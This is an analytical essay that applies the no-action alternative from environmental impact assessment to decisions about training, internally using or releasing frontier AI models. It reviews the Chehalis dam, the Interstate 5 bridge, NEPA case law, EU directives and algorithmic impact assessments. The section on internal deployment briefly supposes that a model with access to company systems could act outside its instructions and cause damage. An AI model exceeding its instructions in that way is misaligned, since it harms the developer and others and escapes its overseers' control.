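# The No-Action Alternative in Environmental Impact Assessment as a Model for Decisions about Frontier AI

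## What the no-action alternative is, and what it would mean for an AI model

In an environmental impact assessment, an authority studies the effects of a proposed project before deciding whether to approve it. The assessment describes the project and other ways of meeting the same aim, and compares their effects on the surroundings. It also describes the option of not carrying out the project, which American agencies call the no-action alternative. A company about to train or release a very capable AI model could likewise describe the option of not doing so. Few people have written on whether it should, so most of the arguments come from environmental law or from related debates about AI.

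### A dam, a mitigated dam and no dam

The Chehalis River in southwest Washington State has repeatedly flooded homes, farms and the Interstate 5 motorway. A local flood district wants to build a dam near the town of Pe Ell and alter an airport levee downstream. The Washington Department of Ecology explained in *Environmental report analyzes impacts of proposed Chehalis River flood reduction project* (2025) that the river would run freely through the dam most of the time. In a major flood, the operators could close the gates, hold back up to 62,000 acre-feet of water and release it over several weeks.

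The Daily World (2025) reported that building the dam could protect more than 1,000 structures from major flood damage for the next 60 years. It would also harm salmon and steelhead trout, block animals' migration routes, and warm the water by reducing shade along the banks. The district could instead build with mitigation, meaning added measures that reduce the harm. It has already moved the site about 1,000 feet upstream, revised the design so that fish can pass, and drafted plans to offset other damage. The department found that the project would put additional burdens on salmon even with fish passage and other mitigation.

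In the Washington Department of Ecology's *Revised draft environmental review of proposed Chehalis River Basin Flood Damage Reduction*, the no-action alternative is to build no dam and leave the levee unimproved. The department expects conditions on the river to worsen under this alternative. Without significant restoration work, climate change would bring more frequent and higher floods and put native fish at greater risk. Salmon would decline with or without the dam, but the dam would probably make the decline steeper. The department also studied smaller "local actions" against flood damage, which are a separate alternative because people would still be acting to address the floods.

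The department's analysis does not decide whether the dam goes ahead; a separate board decides whether to pursue it. Washington assessed the dam under its own state law, and the Army Corps of Engineers is also running a federal review. Assessment is likewise separate from approval under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the US statute that requires federal agencies to assess their major actions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), an agency must study the effects and consider alternatives, but it may still choose a damaging one. In the Supreme Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, but historically 1% or less have led to an environmental impact statement, the detailed report for actions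 with significant effects.

### The future without the project is a forecast

An assessor measures a project's effects against a baseline, the expected state of the world without the project. The assessor has to predict this baseline rather than simply measure present conditions, because a dam or a road lasts for decades, and the world will change in that time whether or not anyone builds it.

A second project on Interstate 5 shows how much the choice matters. Oregon and Washington want to replace the ageing bridge that carries the motorway over the Columbia River between Portland and Vancouver, Washington. When the planners published their draft assessment, OPB (2024), the Oregon public broadcaster, quoted them as offering "a baseline understanding of future conditions", with forecasts for 2045. The no-action alternative in the Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *Final Supplemental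 Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), called "No-Build", also describes 2045.

The bridge carried 143,400 vehicle trips a day in 2019. Planners expect 180,000 in 2045 if nobody replaces it (the No-Build forecast), and 175,000 if the new bridge opens with its tolls and light-rail line. Traffic with the project would be 22% higher than in 2019 but 3% lower than in the No-Build forecast. The planners also forecast 28% more crashes without the project than today, and 13% fewer with the project than without it, which puts crashes with the new bridge about 11% above the present level. Someone who compared the project with present conditions would conclude that it makes the road more dangerous, but the planners' comparison with the No-Build forecast supports the opposite conclusion.

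Forecasts can be wrong, and this bridge allows a rough check. The no-action forecast for an earlier replacement project, which the two states abandoned in 2014, was that daily traffic demand would rise by more than 35% in twenty years. Between 2005 and 2019, daily trips rose from 134,000 to 143,400, or 7%. The current No-Build forecast for 2045 is roughly the level that a 35% rise would have produced by about 2025. The check is only rough because demand and counted trips differ. Congestion deters some drivers from using the bridge, and many already take the longer route over Interstate 205. Congestion roughly doubled, from between 4 and 6 hours a day to nearly 12, though some of that increase may come from a change of definition. The earlier planners counted speeds below 35 miles per hour, and the present ones count speeds below 45.

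A modelled baseline also leaves things out. The Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *Transportation* chapter covers average weekdays and does not explicitly capture crashes, bad weather or the times when the old bridge opens for ships. The recommended new bridge has a fixed span and would never open, so leaving out the openings probably makes doing nothing look slightly better than it would be. Rules about what to count also affect the baseline. The Washington department included climate change in its baseline for the Chehalis without a dam, but the federal agencies behind the bridge left climate analysis out of theirs, following executive orders of 2025.

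### Two meanings of "no action"

No action is both a baseline for comparing the other options and an option a decision-maker can choose. The Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *Description of Alternatives* uses its No-Build option in both ways. What choosing no action means depends on what is already happening. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) explains this clearly. It is a memorandum from the White House office that oversees NEPA, and lawyers and planners call it the Forty Questions.

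Suppose an agency is updating its plan for managing a tract of public land, and existing programmes will continue there while it drafts the new plan. The Council advised that "no action" in such a case means continuing under the existing plan, so assessors compare the projected effects of the new plan with those of the old one. The Council said that imagining the land with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise".

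When someone asks a federal agency to permit a new project, "no action" means that the proposed activity does not take place. The Chehalis dam is an example. The bridge fits both descriptions, because not building the new one means keeping the old one in service.

The Council added that the description of no action should include what other people would predictably do as a result. If refusing permission for a railroad to a facility would lead to a new road and more trucks, the agency should include those effects. The Council also wanted agencies to analyse no action even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act. It reasoned that the analysis would provide a benchmark for the size of the other options' effects, and would inform the public, the President and Congress, which can change what it has ordered. This reasoning could be extended to an AI developer that feels unable to stop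 because of its competitors. The developer could still describe what stopping would look like, for readers who have the power to change those circumstances.

This guidance is no longer in force. The memorandum explained regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* page lists as rescinded, and the Council marks its own copy of the memorandum as withdrawn. The distinction between the two meanings does not depend on the guidance's legal status.

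### Training, internal deployment and release

The Council was writing about land plans and railroads, so applying its distinction to AI requires some account of how a model comes into use. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level reached so far. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues also include danger in the definition. They use the term for highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a given model can do.

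A developer typically trains a model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions, using a very large amount of computing hardware. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to decline risky ones. The developer can store the finished weights as a file, copy them and run the model.

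Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model inside the company, before or without release. Staff may use it to write software, analyse experiments or help build the next model. Release gives outsiders access to it. The developer can offer it as a chatbot, let other firms' software send requests to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

Both of the Council's meanings of "no action" apply here. A new model is a project, and no action means that the developer does not train it. But the developer usually also has a continuing business, with earlier models that customers will go on using. No action at the training stage therefore includes those earlier models and whatever other companies make. Using a world without AI as the no-action alternative would be the academic exercise that the Council warned against.

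Declining to proceed means something different at each of three points.

| Decision | What "no action" means | Risks that remain | Benefits forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Do not train the model | Those of existing models and of other developers' new ones | All uses of the model, and anything its tests would have taught |
| Internal deployment | Train the model but do not use it | Theft of the weights; a later decision to use them after all | The work the model would have done for staff, and all outside uses |
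| Release | Use the model internally but do not release it | Theft; misuse by insiders; damage the model does through the company's own systems | Customers' uses; study of the model by outside researchers |

The entries apply the environmental idea to AI. A developer that does not train a model creates no file that could be stolen and no new capability to worry about. But it gives up more than if it stopped at any later stage, and it knows less about what it is giving up. Anderljung and colleagues observed that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in training, and useful ones presumably can too. The bridge planners had a model of each future, whereas an AI developer that has not begun training has at best a vague idea of the future with its model. The comparison is therefore weakest when stopping would prevent the most harm.

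Once the weights exist, the developer can learn more about the model by testing it, but testing requires running it. A company that intends to train a model without using it would have to define where evaluation ends and use begins, and keep the weights secure for as long as it had them. The decision not to use the model is also easy to undo, since the company could reverse it within hours under new managers or after a bad financial quarter.

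Using a model internally without releasing it keeps it from outside criminals unless they steal it, but people inside the company can still misuse it. A model with access to the company's computers can also make destructive mistakes there or act outside its instructions, and the damage may spread beyond the company. Internal use speeds up the developer's research, but the public benefits only from whatever results reach it. Customers who would have used the model may turn to a rival's instead, much as freight moves to trucks in the Council's railroad example.

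The baseline shifts as the developer moves from one decision to the next. By the time a company considers releasing a model, it may already be using the model internally, and continuing to do so would count as "no action" in the Council's first sense. An assessment written only at that stage would include the risks of internal use in the baseline and compare release against it. This would be like first assessing the Chehalis dam after it was built, when the only open question was whether to close the gates.

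A developer can also release a model to varying degrees. Anderljung and colleagues described a range from deploying a model without restriction to not deploying it at all. The options in between, which involve deployment under safeguards, are the AI counterpart of the mitigated dam. For proposals with a very large number of possible versions, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to analyse a reasonable sample across the full spectrum. Its example was an agency deciding how much of a forest to set aside as wilderness, which might analyse 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent. A developer could likewise analyse no release, access for a few vetted testers, a public service with safeguards, and published weights.

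People who accept that these options exist can still disagree about what a developer owes the public, and there are four main positions. The mildest is that developers should compare the future with the model to the future without it, publish the comparison, and remain free to decide. A stricter position, based on EU habitats law, is that a harmful model should be refused unless there is no alternative and an overriding public interest requires it. The third is that risk thresholds are enough. Someone sets an acceptable level of risk in advance, and a model below that level may proceed without any comparison to a future without it. The fourth is that AI developers should not adopt environmental assessment at all, because such assessments take a lot of time and money and do too little to improve decisions.

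## What impact-assessment law requires

The mildest of those four positions is that a developer should publish a comparison and then decide freely. American law required something close to this of federal agencies from the late 1970s until 2025. It is now unclear how much of that duty remains, because Congress has reworded the statute and the White House has withdrawn the regulations that explained it. European Union law requires a forecast of what would happen without the project, but has never listed taking no action among the options a developer must compare.

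### From "alternatives" to "no action"

NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970. Section 102(2)(C) required federal agencies to write a detailed statement about any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement had to cover the action's impact, its unavoidable harms, "alternatives to the proposed action", the relationship between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitments of resources. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* reproduce this original list. Congress did not specify whether doing nothing counted as an alternative, and it did not require alternatives to be feasible or to serve the same purpose as the project.

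A separate provision, then lettered section 102(2)(D), required agencies to "study, develop, and describe appropriate alternatives" for proposals that involved unresolved conflicts over the use of available resources.

The rules of the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, did not require its hearing boards to consider environmental factors unless a participant raised them. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, challenged these rules before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the court ordered the Commission to revise its rules in four respects.

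Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the study of alternatives was meant to put every possible approach before the official, "including total abandonment of the project", because only then was the official likely to reach the best decision. The court also applied NEPA to plants whose construction the Commission had approved before 1970, since they still needed a licence to operate.

A 1972 decision in the Environmental Law Reporter described weighing environmental harm against the economic cost of abandoning a half-built plant as central to *Calvert Cliffs*. The Commission had not done this weighing when it decided not to suspend a construction permit. The more a company spends during a review, the more it loses by stopping, so delay can settle the outcome before anyone has made that comparison.

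The Council on Environmental Quality issued interim guidelines in 1970 on how agencies should comply with the National Environmental Policy Act and revised them in 1971 and 1973, according to its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The 1973 guidelines gave taking no action and postponing action until further study as examples of alternatives. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council to replace its guidelines with regulations, and ordered agencies to comply with the regulations.

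The 1978 regulations called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the environmental impact statement and instructed agencies to "include the alternative of no action". This instruction was separate from the duty to evaluate reasonable alternatives, so an agency could not omit the no-action alternative on the ground that it was unreasonable or failed to achieve the project's purpose. When the agency announced its decision, it also had to identify the alternative that was best for the environment. This was often the no-action alternative, and an agency that chose to build then had to acknowledge publicly that not building would have been better for the environment.

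The Council kept the instruction when it revised the regulations in 2020 and 2024. For more than four decades, the express duty to include a no-action alternative came from a regulation, while the statute mentioned only "alternatives".

### What Congress wrote in 2023

Congress amended the statute in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a law mostly about the federal debt limit. Under the new section 102(2)(C)(iii), an agency must describe a reasonable range of alternatives to what it proposes. It must also analyse any negative effects that not going ahead would have on the environment, "in the case of a no action alternative". The alternatives must be technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal".

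The U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), as amended, mentions no action for the first time, but the clause is hard to make sense of. Taken literally, it calls for an analysis of no action but limits the alternatives to those that meet the proposal's purpose and need, which no action normally fails to do. The purpose and need is a statement of what a project is for, and the Act requires one in every environmental document. If a bridge project exists to carry more traffic safely over a river, keeping the old bridge does not meet its purpose. The same is true of nearly every proposal, since people rarely propose a project to achieve something that will happen anyway.

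Lawyers could resolve this in at least three ways, and each has a weakness.

If an agency applied the purpose requirement to every alternative and excluded the no-action alternative, the statute's words about no action would have almost no effect. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

The statute could also be read to require agencies to consider no action, with the purpose requirement applying only to alternatives that involve doing something. This reading fits four decades of practice and explains why Congress wanted an analysis of not implementing the proposal. However, Congress chose more conditional wording instead of copying the short instruction from the 1978 regulations.

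On a third interpretation, the agency decides whether to include no action as an alternative, and must analyse the harms of not proceeding only if it does. This is probably the most natural meaning of "in the case of". It would be an odd duty, though, because an agency could avoid the analysis by omitting the alternative.

The grammar supports the optional interpretation, although the history supports the compulsory one. The Supreme Court's major 2025 NEPA decision did not settle the question because that case concerned which effects an agency had to study.

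The clause is also lopsided, since it mentions the negative impacts of not implementing a proposal but not the positive ones. Requiring the negative ones makes sense, because if an agency refuses a wind farm, a coal plant may run for longer, and readers should know that. But leaving a place alone usually has environmental benefits too. An agency would have to cover these indirectly, as harms of the proposed action, which another clause requires it to describe.

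Under the 2023 wording, a report on the Chehalis dam might describe worse floods and fewer salmon in its chapter on the future without the dam, and leave the dam's own harm to the fish for another chapter. The report would contain all the information, but it would not set the harms and benefits of not building the dam side by side. An AI developer that copied this wording could likewise list the medical research and software repairs that the public would forgo in its section on not releasing a model, and leave the avoided misuse to a chapter on risk.

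The Act's provision on unresolved conflicts over resources gives some support to the view that agencies must still consider stopping. Judge Wright drew his remark about total abandonment partly from this provision, which is still in force. Congress relettered it in 1975 and again in 2023, and it is now section 102(2)(H). It does not require an alternative to meet the purpose and need, so a challenger could argue that it still covers abandonment, as *Calvert Cliffs* held. But that argument would rest on a lower court's opinion from 1971 and would help only where a proposal involves such a conflict.

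The 2023 amendments also limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. The agency normally has two years to finish the statement. It need not undertake new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and delay are reasonable. If no action, the future without the project, is not one of the alternatives, it is harder to argue that research into that future is essential to choosing among them.

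### The agency may still choose the harmful option

In *Calvert Cliffs*, Judge Wright thought a court could probably overturn an agency's decision on its merits, and not only for faulty procedure, if the agency had balanced costs and benefits arbitrarily or had clearly given too little weight to the environment. The Supreme Court later took a much narrower view of NEPA.

The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company needed a Forest Service permit to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Service studied five levels of development, from no action to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time, and recommended a resort for 8,200. Washington's game department warned that the resort and the development it would attract could cut the valley's mule deer herd by more than half.

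The Supreme Court held that NEPA left this choice to the Forest Service. Once the Service had followed the procedure, it could have decided that skiing justified the loss of "15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the herd. The study had included the no-action alternative from the start, but this did not require anyone to choose it or to prove that the resort was worth the damage.

*Robertson* also required a reasonably complete discussion of measures that could mitigate the harm, but not a final, detailed plan for carrying them out. The Service could therefore approve the resort even though some of the promised protection for the deer depended on what state and county officials did later. A comparison among a project, a mitigated project and no project is less informative when the mitigation may never happen.

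The Court also held that NEPA itself did not require agencies to analyse the worst case. The Council had once required that analysis when agencies lacked important information. In 1986 it replaced the rule with a duty to consider reasonably foreseeable impacts, including low-probability catastrophes, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, and the Court accepted the change. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about severe events that have never happened. An assessment duty based on NEPA would not bring those events into the comparison unless someone wrote a rule for them, as the Council did.

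The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin's oil fields to the national network. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it after preparing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found the statement inadequate, partly because the Board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring. The Supreme Court reversed on 29 May.

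Scarlett (2025), chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, summarised the decision for federal agencies in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Courts must give agencies "substantial deference" about what to study and in how much detail. Agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that a third party would have to start.

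After *Seven County*, an agency assessing no action may still count the lorries that would replace a refused railway, as the Council once advised, but a court is unlikely to require it. The Court also indicated that a flaw in a statement need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better analysis. A challenger who shows that an agency neglected the no-action alternative could therefore still fail to overturn the approval.

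The procedure still matters. The agency's final decision must be reasonable and reasonably explained, and opponents can use the published comparison in politics as well as in court. An official who reads about the consequences of refusing a proposal may also decide to refuse it.

NEPA does not give agencies the power to refuse a project, so that power has to come from another law. In the skiing case, it came from the Forest Service's authority over permits in national forests. NEPA also does not apply to a private company's project that involves no federal approval, money or control. If lawmakers copied only the assessment duty for AI, the developer would both write the comparison and make the decision. Lawmakers would need a separate licensing law to let an outside authority choose no action.

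### The rules after the 2025 rescission

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council on Environmental Quality had based its regulations. The Council concluded that without the order it might lack the authority to bind other agencies, so it removed the regulations, effective 11 April 2025. It received about 108,000 public comments, most of them form letters, and confirmed the removal without changes in a final rule published on 8 January 2026. The removed regulations included the requirement that every environmental impact statement include a no-action alternative.

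Each agency now has its own procedures. The departments of Energy, Defense, Transportation and Agriculture were among those that issued new ones in mid-2025. Scarlett offered agencies a non-binding template and told them to describe how they would comply with the Act "with the goal of prioritizing efficiency and certainty over any other policy objectives". In her memorandum, she repeated the 2023 clause on alternatives without explaining whether it requires agencies to consider a no-action alternative.

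The Department of the Interior, which manages national parks and much of the public land in the western states, has moved most of its bureaus' NEPA rules out of regulations and into a handbook. It rescinded about 80% of the earlier regulations, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* page.

The first version of the handbook, from July 2025, told bureaus that they could omit the no-action alternative from an environmental assessment, the shorter document for projects whose effects are probably not significant. One commenter pointed out that the handbook did not make clear whether a full environmental impact statement had to include the alternative. The Department of the Interior agreed in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, published on 24 February 2026, and revised an appendix to the handbook to encourage, but not require, bureaus to include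 the no-action alternative in both documents.

The department's reason was that a no-action alternative is often useful for comparison but not always necessary. A bureau will in any case describe a project's effects as changes to "the prevailing circumstances", which it covers in a chapter on the affected environment. The department thinks this baseline can serve the same purpose as a no-action alternative.

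This argument has two weaknesses, and the first is its baseline. Prevailing circumstances are present conditions, and a bureau that measured change only from the present would count the new Interstate 5 bridge as a danger. A careful bureau can add expected trends to its description of the affected environment, but the duty to describe the no-action alternative used to require this.

The department's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 amendment. Congress asked for an analysis of the negative impacts of not implementing a proposal. A description of existing conditions does not provide that analysis because it does not cover what happens after a refusal. The department can answer that the clause applies only "in the case of" a no-action alternative, so a bureau that has none need not provide the analysis. That reading is defensible, but it depends on the interpretation that makes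 the duty optional.

The department can also update a handbook more easily than a regulation, which gives it flexibility but may lead to inconsistency, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. The firm also noted that bureaus generally need not circulate drafts for public comment. They must still invite comments on alternatives when they announce an environmental impact statement, which may be the public's only chance to ask a bureau to study no action.

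The Bureau of Land Management also withdrew its 184-page NEPA handbook in *Rescission of H-1790-1* (2026), dated 26 March. The bureau explained that much of the content referred to regulations that the Council had rescinded or the department had revised.

It will take some time to see how much practice changes. Interior will keep applying its earlier procedures to applications that are sufficiently advanced, and Scarlett advised agencies to consider relying voluntarily on the old regulations to finish reviews already under way. The 2026 statement for the Interstate 5 bridge includes a no-action alternative, but because work on it began years before the rescission, it is weak evidence of what agencies will do in reviews that begin now.

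In July 2025 Congress let a project's sponsor pay a fee for a faster review, with a deadline of 180 days for an environmental assessment and one year for an environmental impact statement, but it did not change the clause on alternatives. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow the effects that agencies must study and restrict lawsuits over their reviews. The bill also needed the Senate's approval. Interior's February 2026 rule still quoted the 2023 wording on alternatives as current law.

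### European and international rules

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive applies to public and private projects such as motorways, large power stations and major industrial plants. The developer writes a report, and a public authority takes it into account when deciding whether to give consent. The current directive, adopted in 2011 and amended in 2014, requires more than the 1985 original, under which the developer only had to outline the main alternatives it had studied, where appropriate.

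The report must now describe "the reasonable alternatives studied by the developer" and give the main reasons for the choice, including a comparison of environmental effects. The directive's examples of alternatives all involve building something, but with a different design, technology, location, size or scale. A developer that never studied not building as an alternative has no express duty to describe it as one.

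In *Holohan* (2018), a case about a road scheme in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the wording that applied before the 2014 amendments. It held that a developer must give information on the environmental effects of every main alternative it studied, even one it rejected early. The ruling does not require a developer to study a particular alternative in the first place.

A different provision covers the future without the project. The report must describe the current state of the environment, which the directive calls the baseline scenario, and outline how it would probably evolve if the project did not go ahead. The developer must do this as far as it can assess "natural changes" with reasonable effort. That wording suits an eroding coastline or a wood recovering from a fire. It fits AI poorly, because people, including other AI developers, would cause most of the changes in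 a world without a particular model, so anyone adapting the directive to AI would have to rewrite the phrase.

Like NEPA, the directive does not dictate the final decision. In *Leth* (2013), a woman who owned a house near Vienna's airport sought compensation after the authorities had allowed the airport to expand without an assessment. The Court of Justice explained that the directive neither sets rules for weighing environmental effects against other considerations nor prohibits projects that may harm the environment. The EU's separate habitats law does forbid some harmful projects.

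The EU's Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive of 2001 covers government plans and programmes. A regional transport plan, for example, can commit to a motorway long before anyone applies to build a section of it. The authority preparing such a plan must outline how the environment would probably evolve without it. The authority must also identify, describe and evaluate the effects of reasonable alternatives, including any it had not already studied. But it judges what is reasonable in light of the plan's objectives, which creates the same difficulty as purpose and need in the United States. Having no plan will rarely achieve those objectives, so the authority can usually treat that option as only a baseline.

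The Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty on projects in one country that could cause significant environmental harm in another, is more explicit. The assessment documents must include, "where appropriate", "reasonable alternatives" to the project "and also the no-action alternative". "Where appropriate" might apply to the no-action alternative as well, but "and also" suggests a separate item. The no-action alternative is also among the subjects that the two governments may discuss in their consultations. The country where the project would be located makes the decision, but it must take due account of the assessment and the consultations. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

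| Law | Decisions it covers | Forecast of the future without the proposal | No action as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA under the 1978 regulations | Major federal actions | Part of describing no action | Required |
| NEPA since the 2025 rescission | Major federal actions | No express general duty | Unclear; Interior encourages it |
| Environmental Impact Assessment Directive | Large public and private projects | Required | Not expressly required |
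| Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive | Public plans and programmes | Required | Only if reasonable in light of the plan's objectives |
| Espoo Convention | Listed projects likely to cause serious cross-border harm | Part of describing no action | Listed in the required documents |

A developer has to explain more if not acting is an option than if it is only a baseline. An AI developer following the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive could forecast the world without its new model, then compare a limited release, a public release with safeguards and a release of the weights. It would have to give its main reasons for choosing among those three. A reader could work out from the forecast what not releasing the model would mean, but the developer would not have to explain why it had rejected that course. Under a rule like the 1978 American one, not releasing would be a fourth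 option, and the developer would have to discuss it alongside the others. If lawmakers also borrowed from Espoo, a foreign government whose citizens the model could harm would be entitled to see that discussion and to raise it with the developer's own government.

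## The case for making developers compare and publish the option of not proceeding

Under the mildest of the four positions, a developer must publish a comparison but may train or release the model anyway, much as the Forest Service was free to approve the ski resort in *Robertson*. The case for this duty therefore depends on what people learn from writing and reading the comparison.

### Why a comparison helps even if the developer can ignore it

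Organisations often decide against building an AI system, or abandon one partway through, but most research on responsible AI concerns deployed systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched academic papers, journalism and industry reports for reasons to stop and sorted them into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, difficulties during development, changes inside the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then studied cases from an AI incident database and a survey of practitioners, and found that organisations often stopped for reasons unrelated to ethics.

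A company that cancels a model because computing costs too much has already weighed proceeding against not proceeding, but only from its own point of view. The comparison leaves out people whom criminals might use the model to defraud, unless the company expects them to sue. It also leaves out patients who might benefit from research done with the model but would never be customers. A duty to publish the comparison would require the developer to consider both groups.

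Chappidi and Singh point out that stopping can spare the public a useless or unethical system, but can also deprive people of a well-designed one. They cite research by Mun and colleagues on how ordinary people view the possible effects of not developing AI tools. People preferred to avoid treating technology as the answer to every problem, but they also feared losing benefits.

Publication also lets outsiders check the developer's assumptions. A developer can defend almost any release by claiming that a rival would soon release something similar. In a published comparison, the developer would have to say when it expected the rival's release and give its evidence, and other people could later see whether it was right.

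The data analysis company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its software for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the City Council. After journalists reported on it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) argue that an assessment before deployment would have brought a more rigorous review and might have led to outright rejection. This is a guess about one city, where the arrangement was exposed by journalists rather than by an assessment. Still, the case suggests that officials may decide differently once other people know what they are deciding.

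The no-action alternative also helps readers judge safeguards, because they cannot tell whether releasing a safeguarded model does more good than harm without an estimate of what would happen if it were not released. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and expects 150 serious break-ins a year if it releases the model without safeguards and 70 if it releases it with them. The safeguards more than halve the number of break-ins, but the effect of the safeguarded release depends on how many there would be without the model. If there would be 50, the release adds 20, whereas if there would be 90, because the people defending computer systems would lack a useful tool, it prevents 20.

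### Impact statements for police software

Some American police departments use software that analyzes past data to predict where crimes will happen or who is likely to be involved. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, argued that departments were adopting these tools without understanding how well they worked or whether they affected racial groups unequally. He proposed requiring departments to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting such a tool. He based the statement's contents on the 1978 NEPA regulations and concluded that five of the six items in their list on alternatives would transfer directly, including the no-action alternative.

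Under Selbst's proposal, if a tool would discriminate to an unacceptable degree and the police department could not prevent it, the department would have to actively consider doing without the tool and describe the predictable results, such as limits on enforcing the criminal law. Selbst wanted the comparison to show whether adopting the software would be better or worse than existing discrimination, because he did not assume that policing without it was fair.

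Selbst expected departments to neglect this part. Police, like many other institutions, tend to look for reasons to adopt new technology, and companies often sell these tools as a way to save money. The department keeps the savings, while residents bear the harm. AI developers have a similar incentive, since they receive the revenue from a release while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Selbst also wanted departments to finish the statement before committing money, because officials who had already spent it would be asking how to proceed rather than whether to.

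Selbst thought that lawsuits by people who suffer harm, which lawmakers could rely on instead, would usually fail. Under American employment discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. The person suing must then point to an equally effective practice that discriminates less. With predictive software there may be no clear candidate, because a lopsided result can come from biased crime data, the choice of what to predict, or the details used by the software, and it is often impossible to tell how much each contributed. Selbst concluded that the only way to be sure such a system will not discriminate is not to use it, though he noted that other methods reliably discriminate as well.

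Lawsuits over a frontier model could fail for a similar reason. If a criminal used the new model together with an older one and public websites, a victim would struggle to prove what the new model had contributed. An assessor working in advance faces the same uncertainty but can publish a range of estimates, whereas a court has to decide whether the developer is liable.

In one of Selbst's examples, Chicago dropped a promised safeguard. The city drew up a list of people likely to be involved in crime and planned to offer them help from social services, but instead used the list to choose people for greater surveillance. Anyone who had compared the original plan with having no list would have assessed a project that never happened. A developer that promises safeguards should therefore also describe a release in which it later weakens or drops them, and compare that with not releasing.

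Selbst would have let a department avoid the full statement if it reduced the discrimination enough at the design stage. He accepted this because the purpose of the scheme was better design. The same exemption would be a mistake for frontier models. A developer could qualify by adding safeguards and never have to compare the safeguarded model with no model. In the break-in example, that comparison showed whether the release was worthwhile.

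Small police departments might not be able to afford these statements. Selbst replied that some expense would be useful, because departments were adopting cheap technology without much thought, and a cost might make them ask whether they needed it. He also suggested that states could share the work. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can afford to write a report, although the delay may cost more than the report itself.

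Selbst accepted that a mainly procedural duty might not restrain a police department determined to discriminate, and he called it a first step. But he also wanted courts to review the substance of a department's choice, which American courts do not do under NEPA. Under his proposal, judges could give extra weight to preventing discrimination, as long as they did not simply substitute their own judgement for the department's. A rule that left AI developers entirely free to decide whether to proceed would be weaker than the one he proposed for the police.

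### How other assessments of AI treat non-use

Reisman and colleagues designed their framework for public agencies that use software to make or support decisions, such as where a child goes to school. Before committing to a system, an agency would disclose its plans, assess the system and invite comments. In the assessment, it would have to explain why the system would, on balance, benefit the communities it affected. If the assessment was inadequate, members of the public could complain to an oversight body or a court, and they should be able to stop the agency from using a system that fails to benefit those communities. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

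This process can end in a decision not to use the system, but Reisman and colleagues do not require the agency to analyse non-use as an alternative. A careful agency would describe the future without the system anyway, because it is hard to work out a net effect without some idea of what would happen otherwise. But a careless one could list the system's benefits and harms and declare the total positive without asking which of them would have occurred regardless.

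Some existing public-sector rules also allow refusal. Reisman and colleagues cite a 2016 law in Santa Clara, California, under which the local Board of Supervisors must approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. The board can vote no, but members who have no account of how the police would manage without the technology can't properly compare approval with refusal.

Other rules focus on how risky a system is. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* is an early version of a questionnaire for assessing and mitigating the risks of an automated decision system. Its roughly 57 questions cover the user's working processes, data and design choices. The answers determine an impact level, which sets the requirements the system must meet under a then-proposed directive. The impact level helps decide how much care a system needs, but it does not measure the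 difference the system makes compared with not using it. For example, a department could receive a low impact level for software that works no better than the clerks it would replace.

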